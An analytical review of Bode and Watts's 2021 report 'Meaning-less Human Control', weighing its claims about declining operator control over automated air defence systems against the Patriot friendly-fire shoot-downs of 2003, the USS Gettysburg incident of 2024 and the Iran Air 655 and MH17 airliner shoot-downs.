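# "Meaning-less Human Control": the 2021 report on air defence systems and autonomous weapons

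## What the report is, and what it means by human control

An air defence system is a set of radars, computers, launchers and interceptors that detect, track and destroy aircraft, missiles or drones. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts 89 states that operate them. Since about 1980, some of these systems have been able to run the whole sequence, from first radar contact to opening fire, while a person watches. That puts them close to autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. States have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, mostly with future technology in mind. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) instead examine how much control operators really have over air defence systems already in use.

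Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts published the report in February 2021 with Drone Wars UK, a British group that campaigns on armed drones. Bode works at the Centre for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark, and Watts was then a lecturer at Hertfordshire University. The Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust funded the report, as did the European Union through AutoNorms, a research project that Bode led. Watts told the UK Parliament that he worked on AutoNorms from September 2020 to September 2022 (Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*). According to CORDIS, the EU's public record of the research it funds, AutoNorms set out to study how norms, meaning shared understandings of what is appropriate, grow out of practice as well as treaty talks. The project won its grant in a 2019 funding round, so the idea that armed forces make norms by using weapons came before the evidence on air defence.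 Bode and Watts also say openly that they want new international law on autonomous weapons.

The main claim of "Meaning-less Human Control" is that human control over air defence systems has become meaningless in some situations. The report uses the word in two senses. First, the operator has no real control, because the machine works too fast, its task is too complex and the demands on the person are too great. Second, control has come to mean less over time, as designers gradually handed more of the work to the machine and the operator went from active controller to supervisor. A single incident can support the claim in the first sense, but supporting it in the second requires comparing the operator's role at different times.

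The claim to test is the qualified one, which applies only "in some situations". Drone Wars UK's launch announcement, *Meaning-less human control*, similarly says that the claim holds "under some conditions". In a short notice on her university's website, also titled *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode (2021) concludes more flatly that the quality of human control "has become meaningless rather than meaningful".

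### From radar contact to launch

Search and tracking radars find and follow an object in the air, and a fire control radar directs the weapon towards it. A command module processes the radar data and plots where an interception could happen. Launchers hold the interceptors, which are missiles or, at short range, bullets. Most systems belong to a wider network and may receive data from radars elsewhere.

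When the radar picks up a contact, the system works out its course and speed. It compares the contact with its approved engagement zones, which are based on data about the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. Some systems also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The operators consult their rules of engagement, the orders that say when and how a force may fire, and the contact is then judged to be a threat or not. If there are several threats, the command module ranks them by pre-programmed criteria. The weapon is then launched.

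The operator's role at that last step depends on the mode. In manual mode, the operator authorises the launch and manages the engagement. In automatic mode, the system can engage targets within pre-set limits unless the operator stops it. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, the companion to the report, describe the automatic sequence for the Phalanx, an American gun that protects ships against missiles in the last few miles. The search radar detects the missile at 10 miles, and the software starts a track and assigns a priority. At 5 miles, a second radar locks on. At about 2 miles, the gun opens fire and continues until it has stopped the target, then turns to the next one or ceases fire. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, would cover the distance from first contact to first shot in a little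 over 40 seconds, and nobody would have to press anything in that time.

### Automated and autonomous

Bode and Watts call a function automated if it runs through a fixed, pre-programmed sequence of actions, and autonomous if sensor input determines which of several permitted actions the machine takes. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner that turns when it meets a chair leg is autonomous, though it isn't intelligent. A command module that can complete an engagement only by following its programmed order of steps is automated, while one that can take different courses of action depending on radar data is autonomous. Bode and Watts concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. It matters little to their argument, since either kind of function makes the system more complex for the person who has to supervise it.

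Definitions of autonomy are also political. The British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", a threshold that critics called unrealisable. A House of Lords committee told the government to bring its definition into line with other countries'. Manufacturers tend to emphasise autonomy to customers and play it down under United Nations scrutiny.

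### Meaningful human control and its three elements

With no agreement on what autonomy is, much of the debate shifted to the human role. In April 2013, Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, proposed the standard of meaningful human control, which requires that people, not machines, in substance control the use of force. Article 36 deliberately left the phrase open so that negotiators could define it. Writing for the organisation in 2016, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set a minimum, under which someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates they should, without knowing what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

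Two 2020 publications set out the idea in more detail. SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross published *Limits of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which leads the civil society effort at the UN talks, published a set of proposed treaty elements. Bode and Watts draw three elements of human control from them. The technological element is control through design, such as limits on target types, predictable behaviour and fail-safes. The conditional element is control over where the system may operate, for how long, and behind what barriers or warnings. The decision-making element is human-machine interaction, meaning how the operator and system divide the work of a targeting decision, and how well the operator can understand and question the system.

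Neither publication ranks the three elements, though their ranking largely determines whether an air defence system counts as being under meaningful human control. The Campaign judged that the Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, both seem to stay within the bounds of such control, because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they shoot at munitions and not at people, and a human can override them. Bode and Watts reply that the other two elements must not outweigh decision-making. They also adopt a demanding standard for decision-making from the scholar Lucy Suchman, which is that people should deliberate about the target before every attack.

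No last-resort defence against a missile seconds away can pass that test, whatever its safeguards. So the disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about which test to apply. Bode and Watts accept that control involves many people at different stages of targeting, well before anyone sits down at a console, but their report concentrates on the operators at the console. A reader who counts strict limits on place and target as real control will judge much less of the human control over these systems to be meaningless.

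### Five levels of control, and how two of them merge

Bode and Watts adapt a scale from Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics, to describe human control at the moment of decision. Operators are in the loop when they take part in choosing and attacking each target, and on the loop when they supervise and can approve or veto.

| Level | What the person does | Position |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack | In the loop |
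| (b) | Chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests | In the loop |
| (c) | Approves a target that the program has selected, before the attack | On the loop |
| (d) | Has a limited time to veto an attack on a target that the program has selected | On the loop |
| (e) | Plays no part; the program selects and attacks | Out of the loop |

Manual mode corresponds to (a) and (b), and automatic mode to (c) and (d). The fit is loose because Bode and Watts, when they describe the launch sequence, call an operator who must approve weapons release "in the loop", but the scale puts approval at (c).

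At (c) the weapon holds fire if the operator does nothing, while at (d) it shoots. Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed (c) becomes (d) in practice. If the system marks a contact as an incoming rocket and asks for approval with five seconds to spare, the operator has no time to call another unit or watch how the contact behaves. Nearly all the available information comes from the system that made the recommendation, and if the system is right, refusing means a hit. The operator then needs a reason to refuse but not to approve, so the approval step works like a veto.

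Something close to this happened with Iron Dome in March 2018. The US Department of Defense has presented Iron Dome as a system that always has a person in the loop. But when heavy machine guns opened fire in the Gaza Strip, the system classified the rounds as a launch towards an Israeli community, and interceptors were fired in salvos. Watts and Bode quote General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defence forces, as saying there was "system over-sensitivity, and we had five seconds to decide". He denied any human or technical error. Even under such pressure, level (c) keeps the advantage that the system doesn't fire if the operator freezes.

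### The catalogue of 28 systems

Watts and Bode published their catalogue on Zenodo, an open archive for research, on 8 February 2021. It covers 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapon systems, the last line of defence for a ship or base, with a range of around 15 kilometres. Another eleven are area defence systems, such as the American Patriot and the Russian Buk, which use surface-to-air missiles to cover a larger area. The remaining six, including the US Navy's Aegis, defend against ballistic missiles.

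The authors chose systems to cover all three types, the leading developers of autonomous weapons (twelve of the 28 are American or Russian), and the period from the 1970s to the present. They deliberately included two systems with a good reputation, the Phalanx and Iron Dome, and three that had shot down airliners. They left out some candidates, such as Russia's A-135, because there was too little public information. They do not give a failure rate, and one cannot be calculated from a sample chosen this way.

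Each entry lists the system's maker, users, history, range, target types and upgrades, and what others have reported about its automation. Human control is hard to measure from outside, so Watts and Bode add two proxies. The first is response time, or how long the system can take to go from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The second is the number of targets it can track or engage at once. An operator with less time and more targets can give less thought to each one.

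| System | Type | Response time | Targets at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kashtan-M (Russia) | Close-in | 3–6 seconds | Engages 6 |
| MANTIS (Germany) | Close-in | 4–5 seconds | No data |
| Pantsir-S1 (Russia) | Close-in | 4–6 seconds | Tracks 20, engages 4 |
| Goalkeeper (Netherlands) | Close-in | 5–6 seconds | Tracks 30, engages 4 |
| Crotale NG (France) | Close-in | 6 seconds | Tracks 8 |
| Rapier FSC (UK) | Close-in | 6 seconds | Engages 2 |
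| Tor-M1 (Russia) | Area | 5–8 seconds | Tracks 10 |
| S-400 (Russia) | Area | 9–10 seconds | Engages 36 |
| Buk-M2 (Russia) | Area | 10–12 seconds | Engages 24 |
| HQ-9 (China) | Area | About 15 seconds | Tracks 100 |

China's Type 730 has response-time figures for only two of its variants. The other eleven close-in and area systems have no figure in seconds. They include the Phalanx and the Patriot, probably the two systems mentioned most in this debate. Aegis has no figure either.

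In the report, Bode and Watts round the response times of five close-in systems to about six seconds and ask whether anyone can deliberate, and if necessary abort, in that time. Surely nobody can when a missile appears at the last moment. But six seconds is how fast the machine responds, and the time a person has to decide can be longer. A slow aircraft on a distant radar leaves minutes. A short response time also doesn't show by itself that the machine picks the target. In the Rapier's entry, an operator finds the target through an optical tracker, holds the crosshairs on it with a joystick, and fires once the track is steady.

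Manual mode does not guarantee good control either. In 1996 a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* locked on to an American A-6 aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing. The gun was under manual control, but the gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early, and the gun destroyed the aircraft.

Watts and Bode acknowledge that their sources are weak. They relied on manufacturers' brochures, ministry press releases, think-tank reports, databases and news stories. A company selling a missile system has reason to advertise full automation, and neither companies nor ministries are likely to publicise failed tests. The rules of engagement are a bigger gap, because they are mostly secret and change with the conflict. A crew may never switch on the automatic mode that a brochure advertises. Watts and Bode ask readers to treat the air defence entries as indicative. *Automation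 and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, their later survey of drones that circle an area before diving on a target, repeats that they cannot know whether anyone has fielded the capabilities it lists.

### Can the entries show a decline?

The catalogue's entries mostly cannot show a decline in human control, because an entry typically gives a single response time, with no earlier figure to compare it with. Several close-in systems were also highly automatic from the beginning. Britain's Sea Wolf entered service in 1979 and the Phalanx in 1980, and both could detect and engage targets automatically, so neither had an earlier period of fuller human control. Bode and Watts also describe a longer history. Gunners in the Second World War kept enemy aircraft in their sights by hand. Jets and missiles then cut the time to react, and after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*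 with missiles in 1967, navies wanted defences that could react faster than people. This is a plausible account of a change between generations of weapons, but most of that change happened before the catalogue starts.

The evidence on upgrades to existing systems is mixed. The Kashtan-M responds faster than the original Kashtan. New algorithms let Dutch Goalkeepers detect targets and switch between them more quickly, and Russian media reported that new control software for the Pantsir would allow units to react while "bypassing the stage of analysis at command posts". Other changes gave operators more information. The 1999 version of the Phalanx added control stations where a person can see and identify a helicopter or small boat before firing. Finland's Crotales received a thermal camera that, according to the manufacturer, shows whether a contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.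 The Goalkeeper programme that brought the faster algorithms also included a display for tracking speedboats by hand. Watts and Bode say that public material is not enough to determine whether Aegis's new software architecture sped up automation.

"Meaning-less Human Control" describes what "appears to be a general trend" towards less human control in some targeting decisions. Its catalogue supports that only weakly. The clearest example is the Patriot, whose makers upgraded the software in the late 1980s so that it could intercept short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. This new task pushed the operator further from the targeting decision. John Hawley, who helped to develop the system and later studied it, called such engagements "too complex and time-limited for direct, in-the-loop human participation".

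## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 and later friendly fire

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between those dates, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Bode and Watts treat the shoot-downs as evidence that operators can lose control of a highly automated system while still sitting at its console. The official investigations support much of this interpretation, but the two batteries failed in different ways.

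### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, ground crew had checked its IFF before engine start, and the pilot had just begun his descent. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. An IFF query got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

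Sources date this shoot-down to 22, 23 or 24 March. The Ministry of Defence puts it at 2348 on 22 March, or 0248 on 23 March local time, and the Royal Air Force confirms that the earlier time is GMT. Bode and Watts mistakenly give 24 March, as does one of their sources, Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

The problem began with track classification, in which the Patriot identified each radar contact by comparing its flight with stored criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a jet descending towards its own airfield met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Ministry describes criteria that somebody had programmed in, although Bode and Watts write that the algorithm "was trained on a data set", which suggests machine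 learning. If the criteria were programmed, people could have narrowed them before the war, at some risk of missing a real missile.

An encrypted IFF reply, known as Mode 4, would still have prevented the engagement. The Patriot's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory cause, though a transponder without power may not have answered in either mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war generally, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody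 had fixed it.

The Ministry's list of causes includes "autonomous Patriot battery operation", which means that the battery was working without its wider network and does not refer to autonomous weapons. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

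Patriot crews were also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry considered this crew fully trained, but on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence. The crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, but the RAF's inquiry also found that those rules were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

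### Who fired at the Tornado?

Bode and Watts say that the United States used the Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars, and that its operators have only a few seconds to veto a launch. But they also quote the Ministry of Defence's statement that "the Patriot crew launched the missile". Scharre states that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, in which it could not fire without human approval, and that the operator gave that approval.

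On the public evidence, a person had to approve the shot at the Tornado and did so, although some sources suggest that Patriot batteries were in an automatic mode. The Defense Science Board called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders made arrangements that let batteries "remain in automatic engagement mode", which implies that they had been in it before. The most likely explanation is that batteries would fire automatically only at ballistic missiles. Hawley calls the setting in use on 2 April "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", and the Tornado had been classified as a different kind of weapon.

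The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the shot, which is level (c) on the scale of control, so the case cannot show what happens when a machine fires unless somebody stops it. The crew also had about a minute to decide, far longer than the few seconds that Bode and Watts describe. Both facts weaken the argument that speed and automatic firing took the decision away from people. The case does support the argument that human approval can be meaningless, because the crew had almost nothing to base their decision on except the system's own label. A rule that a human must approve every launch would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery was already working under one, but tighter criteria or a working data link might have.

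### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On Monday 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that put the radar out of action but did not destroy the battery. Central Command announced the next day that the missile had damaged the radar, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. A defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said the missile knocked the radar out, and that the crew escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the main battery. Bode and Watts write that the missile destroyed the battery, and they date the incident to 25 March, the day of the announcement.

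By then commanders wanted a further check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead.

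Central Command gave a different account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). A Patriot battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the battery was its target. Reports from each of the three made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

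The accounts disagree on whether anyone meant to fire. Scharre agrees with Hawley but cites personal correspondence with him, so he is not a fully independent source. The accounts may be compatible on what the radars detected. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars working close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If that happened, the radars were tracking a real jet and displaying a missile that did not exist. The batteries' agreement was then much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have misled both.

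If Hawley is right, this shoot-down supports Bode and Watts's argument more strongly than the Tornado shoot-down does. Commanders had deliberately required a human step before launch, and in his account it failed because the person taking it did not know, or had forgotten, what the system would do next. In Central Command's version, a person ordered the shot after believing false data, which is closer to what happened with the Tornado. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered that hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

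### Two engagements out of eleven

Bode and Watts report that friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's engagements in the war. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, so the two jets account for two of eleven engagements, or 18.2 per cent. Ding gets 25 per cent, or three out of twelve, by adding the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire. One extra case moves the rate by seven points, so little can be concluded from it. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for two out of eleven runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

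The rate also depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Had there been ninety such missiles, the same two errors would have made up about 2 per cent of engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, friendly aircraft will trigger a noticeable share of even a very reliable classifier's few alarms. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

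### The operator's leftover job

After the shoot-downs, Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's work on the vigilance of Patriot operators. He traces the problem to the origins of automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, an early-1970s defence against nuclear missiles that was designed to operate at the edge of space, in a war where a very high tolerance of risk made sense. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, where its algorithms were "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual situations. When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode against any target.

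Confidence in the Patriot grew after the 1991 Gulf War. The Army credited it with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, but Bode and Watts note that a congressional report put the figure for the war at under 9 per cent. Hawley says the Army nevertheless came to rely on automatic mode and cut its crews' training and experience. He had set out the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper.

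Automation left these crews to watch the system and step in when it went wrong. In Hawley's view, people are very bad at this. A system that is usually right encourages over-trust, which is accepting its output without enough scrutiny. Vigilance is also hard to maintain when nothing happens for hours. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When operators who have only been monitoring have to step in, they must first recover their situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. They may also have lost some of the skills they need through lack of use.

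Bode and Watts call such roles "minimal but impossibly complex". The operator has almost nothing to do for most of a shift, then has to judge whether a system running on more than 3.5 million lines of code has misread a contact, without a good understanding of how the system reached its answer. Better training would help, but Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be. He still thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm a crew that trusts the system too little.

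Over-trust explains the Tornado shoot-down well, and better than lapsed vigilance, which Bode and Watts list among the key factors in the shoot-downs. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew who saw the symbol, had no IFF reply and acted promptly, which doesn't suggest inattention. Ding recounts that the Army's own study began as the "Patriot Vigilance Project", aimed at operators' discipline and alertness, and ended with a warning against blaming them too much.

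Ding puts most of the blame on how the Army bought the system. Raytheon, the main contractor, got feedback from soldiers only near the end of development, when the basic design was too expensive to change. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much. That seems too pessimistic for the Tornado case. The RAF's inquiry thought the system would probably have corrected itself if the crew had delayed firing, and a crew who had practised with false alarms might have waited.

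### What the Army changed

The quickest change came from the Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriots. After the F/A-18 was lost, it withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence and required specific permission from an Air Force controller for every engagement. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so in practice the Patriots were no longer a usable defence. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. The episode shows that an armed force can greatly tighten human control when it wants to, but may lose the weapon's protection by doing so.

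Hawley also credits the Army with accepting that the system is not always right. It added oversight to the chain of command, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. But courses did not become much longer, and routine personnel moves still took operators away before they were truly proficient. Similar errors recurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Scharre had written a year earlier that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shoot-downs. Hawley's more detailed account, from inside the programme, suggests that the corrections were partial.

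### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18F that was coming in to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for one of the missiles. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The *Gettysburg* uses the Aegis combat system, as did USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

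The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the findings in detail. Many of them resemble the Tornado case. The ship's IFF was failing intermittently, and the crew on watch did not know that it was down. Link 16, the data link that shares positions between friendly forces, had been dropping out for days. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having equipment trouble. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning the 21 December strike on Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also points to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

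Here, however, a person clearly made the decision. The investigators found that the captain's order to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" given the information he had. They also found that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shoot-down. The Navy relieved him of command a little over a month later. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, and officials said the IFF software problem affected other ships too.

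The *Gettysburg* incident is good evidence for Bode and Watts's argument, since it shows crews still depending on information they cannot check two decades after the Patriot cases. It does not show a machine taking over the decision to fire. The failures were mostly in identification and communication, which a crew would also need with a fully manual weapon.

### When a pilot fires

Two incidents in 2026 make the comparison with pilots harder to avoid. In March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. Early accounts attributed the losses to air defences, but later ones attributed them to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Later in the year, the United States lost an F-16 after "incorrect targeting" by another of its own aircraft. If these accounts are correct, pilots misidentified friendly aircraft in both incidents, and no air defence system fired.

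An earlier example is the F-16 over Najaf in 2003, whose pilot believed a Patriot battery was an enemy one, according to the Defense Science Board. Ding adds that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. The system's mistaken lock-ons thus helped to cause the pilot's error.

A friendly-fire incident by itself is therefore weak evidence against automation, though none of this shows that the Patriot was not at fault. Pilots also rely on IFF, data links and sensors that classify contacts for them, so a pilot's error is not purely human. To show that automation made such mistakes more common, Bode and Watts would need to know how often air defence crews and pilots each misidentify a friendly aircraft, per encounter. For the Patriot, the Defense Science Board could say only that the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the "millions".

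## Three airliners shot down: 1988, 2014 and 2020

Air defence crews' deadliest mistakes have been shooting down airliners. Bode and Watts study three cases that killed 764 people in total: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. They argue that governments and commentators blame "human error" for such disasters because that seems more appropriate than questioning automated weapons. The official findings partly support them, since "human error" does leave out a lot, but much of what it leaves out has little to do with automation.

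### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus bound for Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airlines and Iran's armed forces. Its route took it towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his team had tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which recorded radar measurements and what most of the operators did at their consoles.

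Bode and Watts say that the decision came at 10:51, four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The investigation found that about seven minutes passed. Four minutes is closer to the time Rogers had, since he learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. He spent most of that time watching the speedboats. He had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he held off because his crew had detected no fighter radar, and he fired when it was about 10 nautical miles away.

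The Airbus was transmitting a civilian transponder code throughout the flight, but about three minutes after take-off the ship's identification supervisor saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigation's best explanation is that the code came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. When an operator selected a contact, the IFF equipment queried the area around it, and the operator had to move that area by hand to follow the contact. The supervisor had selected the Airbus at take-off and left the query on the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a reply from there to the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put the label on the large screens in front of the captain.

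Bode and Watts leave this out of their account, although it supports their argument well. The equipment could make one aircraft's reply look like another's, and a busy operator had to remember a manual step to prevent this. Fogarty recommended looking for a way to make the query follow the selected contact.

The other big mistake was about altitude. According to the tapes, the Airbus climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, where the first missile hit it. In roughly the last half minute before Rogers decided, the tactical information coordinator reported that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking his own console, and said later that he had no reason to doubt the men who reported it. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress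 unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the height of the falling aircraft 33 seconds after the missile struck.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially repeated these errors in public, announcing that the aircraft had been diving and outside its air corridor. The investigation contradicted him on both points, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

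Bode and Watts attribute the altitude error to how Aegis displayed information, especially to a change of track number, the label operators use to call up a contact. The Airbus was first number 4474, but Aegis changed this to 4131 to match the number used by USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate. The old number then went to a US Navy A-6 landing on a carrier, so anyone who called up 4474 would have read the A-6's altitude. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Bode and Watts's own statement that Aegis displayed the Airbus as ascending.

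The investigation found that 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once, and concluded that there was no crossover between tracks. But someone could still have used the airliner's old number, 4474. The investigation's timeline shows a fire-control operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, within about two minutes of the launch, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. The similar speeds could be a coincidence, and the operator who called up 4474 was not the one whose reports of a descent reached Rogers.

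#### USS *Sides*

The *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and shared radar data with it. It did not have Aegis, yet its captain correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat. The two captains were in different situations, so the comparison does not show that Aegis explains their different judgments. The *Sides* was not fighting speedboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Its captain also considered the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar emissions and what earlier flights had done.

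People on both the *Vincennes*, which had Aegis, and the *Sides*, which did not, suspected that the aircraft was civilian, but neither ship got the correct identification to the people who needed it. Two men on the *Sides* identified a civilian flight about three minutes before the launch, though the officer they said they told did not remember hearing it. At about the same time, someone on the *Vincennes* jumped up and told Rogers it was "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the warning, but the aircraft remained labelled as an F-14.

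#### Was Aegis at fault?

Aegis was not designed to identify aircraft types. It did not identify the Airbus as an F-14 or decide to fire. Crowe concluded that it had "performed as designed", and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. In that respect the case is nearly the reverse of the Tornado shoot-down, in which the crew trusted the machine too much.

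But the same officials wanted Aegis changed. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers used could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it aloud from a smaller display. Crowe recommended showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and more work on fitting the displays to their users. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon also promised psychological testing for operators. Bode and Watts report that a seven-year research project later led to changes in the Aegis interface. Poor design made the mistake easier to make and harder to catch, but the decision was still the captain's.

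### Malaysia Airlines 17

On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. The launcher was apparently operating from a field near Snizhne, in territory held by pro-Russian separatists, without its battery's radar and command vehicles. Steve Zaloga, an expert on Russian weapons, said that such a crew would know only that a target was travelling at 33,000 feet. More than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down in the region over the previous four weeks, so the crew may well have expected another military aircraft.

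When Bode and Watts published their report, a Dutch court was still trying four men for their part in obtaining and deploying the Buk. In November 2022 it convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in absentia of murder, and acquitted a third Russian. The international investigators suspended their work in February 2023 because they didn't have enough evidence to prosecute the launcher's crew. In May 2025 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, found that Russia had broken its obligations under air law. Two months later the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the shoot-down. The court thought whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft.

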